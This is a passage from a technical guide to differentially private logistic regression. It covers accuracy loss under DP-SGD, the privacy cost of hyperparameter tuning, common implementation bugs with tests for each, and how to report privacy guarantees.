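E₀·k + (1 − k)·g·(v + s²)/(2(2 − g)), where k = exp(−g(2 − g)·n/d)

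and E₀ is the excess loss at the start. Privacy noise thus has exactly the same effect as extra randomness in the outcomes, with s² added to v. The number of records per feature determines how much of the initial error survives. For g = 0.5, about 47% remains with one record per feature and less than 0.1% with ten.

The formula holds only for noise that grows more slowly than d^(1/4). A typical gradient here has length proportional to √d, so hiding it from an attacker who sees every step would require noise that also grows like √d. The result is therefore relevant mainly to runs that release only the final model, and even then the records used last have little protection.

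### Measured accuracy on real datasets

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* reports the broadest recent test of private logistic regression, covering 33 classification datasets with 748 to 78,053 records and 4 to 111 features. For each dataset and privacy level, models were trained on ten different splits, using DP-SGD with the Adam optimizer on 80% of the records each time. A quarter of the privacy budget, measured as mu², went to choosing among four learning rates.

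The main measure is AUC, the chance that the model gives a random "yes" record a higher score than a random "no" record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table compares private models with ordinary logistic regression. The epsilon values are converted from mu at delta = 0.00001 and hold for replacement adjacency.

| mu | epsilon | AUC lost, logistic regression | Log loss relative to non-private | AUC lost, small neural network |
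|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.125 | 13 times | 0.192 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.093 | 7.5 times | 0.148 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.066 | 4.2 times | 0.095 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.047 | 2.5 times | 0.051 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.034 | 2.2 times | 0.017 |
| 1.6 | 7.6 | 0.024 | 2.0 times | none |

Under strong privacy, logistic regression is more accurate than the neural network, which has more weights for the noise to disturb. Above an epsilon of about 2, the network is more accurate because its flexibility outweighs the harm from the noise. Both models probably lose slightly more accuracy than the benchmark shows, because its features were standardized without privacy.

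At epsilon = 7.6, the private model ranks records nearly as well as the ordinary one, but its log loss is still twice as high. On 12,684 records about whether drivers accept a coupon, the log loss was 1.31 at epsilon = 0.73 and 1.29 at epsilon = 7.6. Predicting 50% for every record would have given 0.69. Reducing the noise barely helped, so the main cause is probably the clipping norm of 0.1, which is tiny for standardized features and makes the model overconfident. The neural network had a clipping norm of 5, and at epsilon = 7.6 its log loss was only 6% above that of ordinary logistic regression.

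The averages conceal large differences between datasets. These are AUC values for private logistic regression on six of them:

| Dataset | Records | Features | epsilon = 0.34 | epsilon = 1.6 | epsilon = 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 23 | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Home equity loans (HELOC) | 10,459 | 23 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Android malware (NATICUSdroid) | 7,491 | 86 | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
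| DNA sequences (Splice) | 3,190 | 60 | 0.757 | 0.902 | 0.930 |
| Heart attack complications (MIC) | 1,699 | 111 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Taiwanese bankruptcy | 6,819 | 94 | 0.666 | 0.792 | 0.884 |

The first five rows fit the theory. With tens of thousands of records and about 20 features, even an epsilon of 0.34 hardly reduces accuracy, while with 15 records per feature the model is barely better than guessing at the same epsilon. The model does much worse on the bankruptcy data than on the malware data, although the two datasets are similar in size and number of features.

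On the Adult census data, which have tens of thousands of records, accuracy also holds up well at low epsilon. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) trained logistic regression on it with a fairness constraint and reached about 85% at epsilon = 1, 82% at 0.1 and 80% at 0.01. The 80% figure is for the most accurate model, so it somewhat overstates typical accuracy. Always predicting the lower income bracket would be right about 76% of the time.

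*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the accuracy of tuned DP-SGD on Adult and a Dutch dataset, for epsilon from 0.01 to 0.5. The data followed the upper part of the S but never reached a flat lower end. Accuracy on these datasets therefore falls gradually as epsilon decreases, with no threshold below which private training suddenly stops working.

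### Coefficients need more data than predictions

A model can predict well and still have inaccurate individual coefficients, because noise can move them furthest in the directions that affect predictions least. This matters to anyone who wants to interpret the coefficients.

Asi, Duchi and Talwar (2025), in *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter*, tested this on US census survey data, using 17 features to predict whether a person's income exceeds $40,000. In the California data, the curvature of the loss was about 300 times as high in its most curved direction as in its flattest. In the Michigan data, the ratio was about 450. Even with tuned settings, DP-SGD had an error of at least 0.1, and Asi and colleagues left it out of the comparison. An error of that size would make the California coefficient for sex, which was about −0.27, hard to interpret, but it would matter much less for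 the Michigan coefficient for schooling, which was about 3.

One method first makes a private estimate of the lowest curvature of the loss, then adds only as much noise as the chosen coefficient needs. If it cannot confirm that the curvature is above zero, it falls back on objective perturbation. The error dropped sharply at around 400,000 records, even though the tests used fairly weak privacy, with epsilon between 2 and 8. A dataset of 50,000 records may thus be far too small for estimating a coefficient this way, even if it is ample for private predictions.

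### Small groups

The number of records per weight also explains which people lose most. Suppose a group of m people has its own weight, attached to a feature that equals a for its members and 0 for everyone else, and that half of them have the outcome "yes". The average loss has curvature m·a²/(4n) along that weight. A gradient error of 1/(mu·n) then shifts the group's scores by about

4/(mu·m·a).

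The size of the whole dataset cancels out, so the other 49,500 records do not help the model learn what is specific to a group of 500.

In the running example, scaling 20 features by their public ranges gives an indicator feature a value of 1/√20, or about 0.22. At epsilon = 1, the formula gives:

| Group size | Typical error in the score | Added log loss from privacy | Added log loss from sampling |
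|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.013 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 1.3 | about 0.2 | 0.01 |

The group loses more accuracy to privacy than to sampling when it has fewer than about 1,100 members. If the indicator had the value 1, the threshold would be 56 members. Trainers can therefore improve accuracy for a small group by giving its indicator a larger share of the permitted length, which leaves less for the other features.

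The table assumes that training reaches the minimum and that there is no penalty. For the group of 500, the curvature along its weight is only 0.000125, so after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 4, about 61% of the initial error in that weight remains. A penalty of lambda = 0.001 holds the weight to about 11% of its proper value, which leaves the group with predictions suited to everyone else. Ordinary training can run longer and use a smaller penalty without affecting privacy. Private training must add more noise for extra steps, and the proof for objective perturbation requires the penalty.

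### Rare outcomes and long feature vectors

The loss of accuracy is also large when one outcome is rare. If a share p of the records has the outcome "yes", the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when p is small, and the error in the predicted log-odds is roughly inversely proportional to the number of "yes" records. This probably explains much of the poor result on the bankruptcy data, where about 3% of the 6,819 companies went bankrupt and the training sets contained around 180 bankruptcies, fewer than two per feature.

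Private logistic regression did even worse on a dataset of 2,584 mining shifts, about 7% of which preceded a dangerous seismic event. Its AUC was 0.56 at epsilon = 0.34 and 0.62 at epsilon = 7.6. PrivTab, the pretrained model that the same benchmark introduces, makes predictions from a noisy summary of the data. Its AUCs were 0.73 and 0.76. Privacy alone does not require a loss this large, so part of it comes from learning every weight from scratch. The datasets compared here differ in more than the share of rare outcomes, and AUC does not separate the errors in each class.

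Records with long feature vectors are more exposed to noise in the weights. If each weight has an independent error with standard deviation s, a record's score has an error of s·|x|, and its expected loss rises by about

½ · p(1 − p) · |x|² · s²,

where p is now the predicted probability. At the same p, a record of length 1 loses 16 times as much as one of length 0.25. Shortening long vectors before training limits this error but distorts the prediction. If the trainer halves a vector of length 2 and the weights stay the same, a score of 2 becomes 1, and the predicted probability falls from 88% to 73%.

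### Is clipping to blame?

One common explanation for unequal losses of accuracy is that clipping reduces the influence of the records the model fits worst. This can happen in logistic regression. In the earlier example of a group with 90% "yes" outcomes, clipping at C = 0.25 without adding noise raised the predicted probability of "yes" to 97%. The average log loss rose from 2.3 to 3.6 for the "no" records and fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the "yes" records.

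But every calculation for small groups above assumed no clipping. Large losses of accuracy remain with C = 1 and scaled features, and they also occur under output perturbation, which needs no clipping for the logistic loss. In the bankruptcy results, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.88 as epsilon increased, even though the clipping norm was 0.1 at every privacy level. The learning rate could also change between privacy levels, but lower noise is the most plausible reason for most of the improvement.

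Too small a clipping norm distorts the predicted probabilities, especially for rare outcomes, and raising epsilon does not correct them. Scaling the features and setting C = 1 avoids this distortion. Noise makes the model worse at telling records apart when a group or outcome has few examples. Reducing this effect requires more records from the group, a higher epsilon or fewer weights to learn.

Noise also makes a single run less predictable. In the fairness experiments on Adult in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, the models had to give positive predictions at similar rates to different groups. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between those rates was about 0.05 wide at epsilon = 0.1 and 0.10 wide at epsilon = 0.01, so two runs with identical settings can treat the same group quite differently. The experiments measured rates of positive predictions,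 not accuracy, so they do not show which group loses more accuracy.

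## Tuning, checking and reporting a private training run

The epsilon of 1.8 for the running example covers a single training run. If the trainer first tries several learning rates or clipping norms on the same records, the choice of settings also depends on those records and can reveal information about one of them.

Suppose a trainer compares learning rates of 1 and 4 on 5,000 validation records without any privacy protection, and the code picks the lower rate in a tie. The models trained at the two rates each classify 4,100 of the 4,999 records other than the target correctly, but only the model trained at the higher rate classifies the target correctly. The code therefore picks 4 if the target is in the data, by 4,101 to 4,100, and 1 if it isn't. Someone who knows all the other records can repeat the comparison and learn from the published learning rate whether the target was in the data,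 even if the final model was trained privately.

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, give a similar example with a support vector machine trained on 40 points. The trainer tunes the objective's penalty on misclassified points. Raising the penalty only lowers accuracy on the original data, but adding eight outliers moves the best value to about 8.

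### Why the best of ten private runs is not private enough

Even when every trial run is private, picking the best of a fixed number of runs can have an epsilon as large as the sum of theirs. Suppose a training method with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0 produces a bad model 73% of the time if a target record is in the data and 27% of the time if it isn't. If the trainer runs it ten times and releases the best model, that model is bad only when all ten are. This happens 4.4% of the time with the target record and 0.0002% of the time without it. The ratio is about 22,000, or e^10, so the whole procedure has epsilon = 10.

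The remedy is to draw the number of runs at random and keep it secret. A bad model may then result from having few runs. Liu and Talwar showed in 2019 that a geometric distribution limits the total to 3 epsilon, whatever the average number of runs. Papernot and Steinke lowered this to 2 epsilon with the logarithmic distribution, which gives k runs with probability proportional to (1 − gamma)^k/k. In the example above, with ten runs on average, the released model is bad 34% of the time with the target and 8% without it, and epsilon is 1.4.

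### How epsilon grows in the running example

DP-SGD has a delta above zero, so the calculation uses Rényi differential privacy (RDP). Let D(alpha) be the Rényi divergence of one run and m the average number of runs. For the logarithmic distribution, the divergence of the whole search is at most

D(alpha) + (1 − 1/alpha′)·D(alpha′) + ln(1/gamma)/alpha′ + ln(m)/(alpha − 1),

where the trainer can choose any order alpha′ above 1. An average of ten runs requires gamma = 0.027. In the running example, D(8) is 0.89 and D(6) is 0.58, so with alpha = 8 and alpha′ = 6 the total is

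0.89 + 0.49 + 0.60 + 0.33 = 2.31.

Converting to delta = 0.00001 adds 1.21, which gives an epsilon of 3.5. A single run has an epsilon of 2.1 by the same method.

Papernot and Steinke also analyze a Poisson-distributed number of runs. The next table compares both distributions with a fixed number of runs, for a trainer who picks one of four learning rates at random for each run. It also gives the chance that the trainer never tries the best rate.

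| Runs (average) | epsilon, fixed number | epsilon, logarithmic | Best rate never tried | epsilon, Poisson | Best rate never tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 45% | 3.0 | 29% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 36% | 3.8 | 8% |
| 20 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 30% | 5.1 | 0.7% |

The logarithmic distribution seems to add little privacy loss, but with an average of ten runs it stops after a single run 27% of the time. The geometric distribution has the same weakness. By a formula in *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025), it needs an average of 27 runs for a 90% chance of trying the best of four settings, while the Poisson distribution needs about nine. The Poisson distribution also did best when Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of a small neural network on the MNIST digits.

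A trainer can instead keep epsilon fixed and add more noise. If the number of runs follows the logarithmic distribution with an average of ten, every run needs a sigma of about 1.35 instead of 1 to keep epsilon at 2.1. With 50,000 records and 20 features, the extra noise would hardly change the model. With a thousand records, it could easily reduce accuracy by more than tuning improves it.

### Cheaper ways to tune

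Tuning on public data uses no privacy budget. If the public data differ from the private population, the chosen settings can perform poorly, but the privacy guarantee still holds. Simulated data are nearly as useful for logistic regression. The trainer can draw 50,000 random feature vectors of norm at most 1, simulate outcomes from weights of a plausible size, and run DP-SGD with the planned noise. This quickly reveals a learning rate that is far too high. But if the simulation is designed to imitate the private records, building it also uses privacy budget.

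Using fixed defaults is simpler still. With scaled features, a clipping norm of C = 1 clips no gradients, and the known curvature of the loss allows a learning rate of about 4, with the weights averaged over the second half of the run. Objective perturbation needs even less tuning, because the choice of solver uses no privacy budget.

If the trainer wants to compare only a few settings on private data, a plain split of the privacy budget between the trial runs and the final run works better. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* used part of the privacy budget for its private logistic regressions to choose a learning rate before the final run. In the running example, a quarter of mu² covers four trial runs with sigma = 3.1, and the rest covers a final run with sigma = 1.1, compared with 1.35 above. The total epsilon does not increase. Because the trial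 runs are noisier, the learning rate they select may be slightly too low for the final run.

The comparison needs protection as well. If the trainer sets aside 5,000 records for validation, adding or removing one of them changes each count of correct predictions by at most 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4.3 to each of four counts makes their joint release 0.46-GDP and shifts each accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Each record is used for either training or validation, so the two epsilons are not added together.

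In *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) let the candidates differ in epsilon, so a trainer can search for the most private model that is accurate enough. The privacy loss is about twice the epsilon of the released run, even if the search also tried runs with much higher epsilons. The obvious alternative, doubling epsilon until a model is accurate enough, can use four times the epsilon needed. Because the final epsilon depends on the data, the trainer can promise participants only a maximum in advance.

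*Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) warns that a good method for selecting the best model may do badly at testing whether any model passes a threshold. Papernot and Steinke's bounds cover only random search. A trainer who uses earlier results to choose later trials needs a separate analysis, such as the adaptive framework DP-HyPO, which *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes.

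### Faults in the code

An accountant calculates epsilon for the algorithm that the trainer describes, but the code may do something else. Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 libraries, and there may well be more, because they stopped checking each implementation after finding one bug.

Their test runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every noisy step. It then runs the program on an adjacent dataset, replacing the output of each noisy step with the recorded one. Everything computed from those outputs should be identical, and the inputs to each noisy step should differ by no more than the declared sensitivity. The test fits into an ordinary test suite and takes two runs, whereas statistical audits, such as those of shuffled training, take thousands.

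One mistake is to clip the batch average instead of each record's gradient. If the code averages 500 gradients and then clips the average to length 1, one record with a very large feature vector can move the result by 1 or more, while the noise is meant to hide a change of 1/500. Dividing each gradient by the batch size before clipping has the same effect. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) traced a false guarantee in a published variant of DP-SGD to this mistake. It is easy to make because standard loss functions average over the batch, so each record's gradient is already divided by the batch size. Splitting the batch into small groups and clipping each group's average is safer, but *DP-Auditorium* (2023) points out that the sensitivity is then 2C rather than C, where C is the clipping length.

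None of these faults shows up when the features are correctly scaled, because no gradient is long enough to need clipping. A test for them has to pass an oversized record directly to the gradient code.

The DP-SGD pseudocode divides by the expected batch size, 500, which is a public constant. If the code instead divides by the actual number of records in the batch, adding one record also rescales the other records' gradients. If those gradients all point one way and the new one points the opposite way, the average moves almost twice as far as it should. In the worst case, this is like halving sigma.

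A trainer who promises protection against replacing a record, but adds noise for a sensitivity of C, which is correct only for adding or removing one, has half the noise required. Such errors are hard to detect from the outside because the model still has some protection. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) audited a program for generating synthetic data whose noise was on the wrong scale. At claimed epsilons of 1 and 2, the audit measured 2.03 and 3.92. An audit that recovered only half of the true epsilon would have missed the error.

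An attacker who knows the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it, so publishing code with a fixed seed removes the protection. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) mentions an official JAX example of DP-SGD that reused a seed for different groups of parameters. In a logistic regression that stores the intercept separately, this mistake could give the intercept and the first weight identical noise, which an attacker could cancel by subtracting one from the other. Private training should use a cryptographically secure generator with a secret seed.

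Computers store only finitely many floating-point values between 0 and 1, so adding noise to two different sums can produce slightly different sets of possible outputs. An output that only one of the sums can produce identifies that sum. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this problem, so the best protection is a noise generator designed to avoid it. Overflow is easier to catch. If one record's gradient overflows, the weights may turn into error values that reveal the record's presence.

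If features are normalized with means, scales or bounds computed directly from the private records, the noise added to the gradients does not protect those statistics. Using public information instead need not reduce accuracy much. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* compared bounds taken from the data with bounds inferred from public descriptions in five case studies with a pretrained model, and accuracy was similar on four of the five datasets.

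| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Clipping the average, or dividing before clipping | Turn off the noise and add a record of length 1,000. The gradient sum should change by at most C. |
| Realized batch size as divisor | Fix the noisy sum and remove a record from the batch. The new weights should stay exactly the same. |
| Wrong noise scale or adjacency | Run the gradient step 10,000 times on an empty batch. The sum should have a standard deviation of sigma·C. Then replace a record by its opposite and compare the change with the sensitivity in the accountant. |
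| Sampler differs from the accountant's | Count batch sizes and uses per record. In the running example, their standard deviations should be about 22 and 3. Zeros indicate shuffling or a fixed order. |
| Weak or reused random numbers | Compare the noise between runs, steps and parameter groups. Any repetition is a fault. Search the code for fixed seeds. |
| Floating-point leakage | Add a record containing the largest number the format allows. The weights should stay finite. Review the noise generator separately. |
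| Normalization on private data | Add a record outside the usual range. Means, scales and bounds should not change unless they come from a private release. |

Another quick check is to retrain with sigma raised to 100. If the model is still accurate, the noise is not reaching the gradients at the right scale.

A full audit is more practical for logistic regression than for large networks because thousands of training runs are feasible, but some audits miss errors that others catch. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* found that, for code that clipped after averaging, a standard audit gave a lower bound on epsilon below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. A more sensitive audit, based on the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, showed otherwise. Similarly, *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) detected the division error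 at every claimed privacy level, while an earlier method missed it when the claimed epsilon was high.

### What to report

To check the claim "trained with epsilon = 1.8", a reader also needs delta, the adjacency rule and the unit of protection. To repeat the calculation, the reader needs the sampler, the accountant, sigma, C, q and T. The privacy statement should also list everything released, including validation scores and checkpoints, because these reveal information too, and explain how the privacy accounting covers tuning and preprocessing.

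Even complete privacy statements can be hard to compare if their deltas differ. For Gaussian noise, epsilon = 8 at delta = 10⁻⁹ is more private than epsilon = 6 at delta = 10⁻⁵, because its mu is lower (1.26 versus 1.31). *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* therefore proposes mu as the main figure to report. The trainer reports the smallest mu that is valid for the full trade-off curve, and can then measure how much it understates the run's privacy, a quantity called regret. If regret is below 0.01, mu overstates an attacker's best advantage by at most two percentage points. The paper finds that regret is below 0.01 for DP-SGD with sigma of at least 2 and at least 400 steps.

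The paper answers two objections. The first, that Gaussian differential privacy is only an approximation for long runs, applies to the central-limit formula but not to a mu computed from the actual curve. The second is that mu and regret are just another pair of parameters, like epsilon and delta. The paper replies that mu is valid whatever the regret, so readers can compare values of mu directly, whereas they can compare epsilons only at the same delta.

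The running example shows some limits of the proposal. Its sigma of 1 falls outside the rule of thumb, so the trainer has to calculate the regret. Poisson subsampling also gives each record a tiny chance of entering all 1,000 batches, so a mu that holds at every false alarm rate would have to be √1,000/sigma, or about 32. A mu of 0.46 covers every delta down to 0.00001, but not arbitrarily small ones. The trainer should therefore state that range alongside mu, which again means reporting two numbers.

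If all we know about an algorithm is one (epsilon, delta) pair with delta above zero, we can't derive a finite mu from it. Mu is also awkward to report for private selection, since the bounds above are in terms of RDP. It makes sense to report both mu and epsilon for a plain DP-SGD run, and epsilon with delta after a random search.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-226, is meant for people who have to judge claims of differential privacy. It arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common hazards in turning the mathematics into software. According to NIST, the final version of March 2025 is worded more precisely than the 2023 draft and comes with flow charts, interactive tools and sample code. The guidance can help a buyer question a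 vendor's claim, but it leaves the balance between privacy and accuracy to each project.

### A statement for the running example

This statement assumes that the trainer used public feature ranges and fixed defaults.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | epsilon = 1.8 at delta = 0.00001; mu = 0.46 for any delta of at least 0.00001 |
| Adjacency | Add or remove one record |
| Unit of protection | One record; each person contributed exactly one |
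| Model | Binary logistic regression with 20 weights, trained on about 50,000 records |
| Algorithm | DP-SGD with C = 1, sigma = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1 on each gradient sum |
| Sampler | Poisson subsampling with q = 0.01; fixed divisor of 500 |
| Length | T = 1,000 steps, or ten passes on average |
| Accountant | PLD accountant in Google's dp_accounting, checked in both directions; version number attached |
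| Preprocessing | Public range for each feature, then division by √20; no statistics from the private data |
| Tuning | None on private data; learning rate of 4 chosen from the known curvature |
| Released | Average of the weights over the last 500 steps |
| Kept secret | Batch membership and sizes, random seeds, unnoised gradients, validation scores |
| Assumed attacker | Knows all other records and sees every noisy gradient sum |
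| Checks | All tests in the table of faults, with code and results attached |

For nontechnical readers, the trainer could add that an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate can detect a person's participation at most about 3% of the time. For replacement adjacency, the general conversion gives an epsilon of 3.6 at a delta of 0.00007, and a direct calculation would give a better figure.

If the trainer had instead picked the best model from a Poisson-distributed number of runs, ten on average, the epsilon in the first line would have to change to 3.8. When tuning raises epsilon substantially, Papernot and Steinke suggest stating both the guarantee for the single run and the guarantee for the whole procedure. The larger epsilon describes the participants' actual risk.
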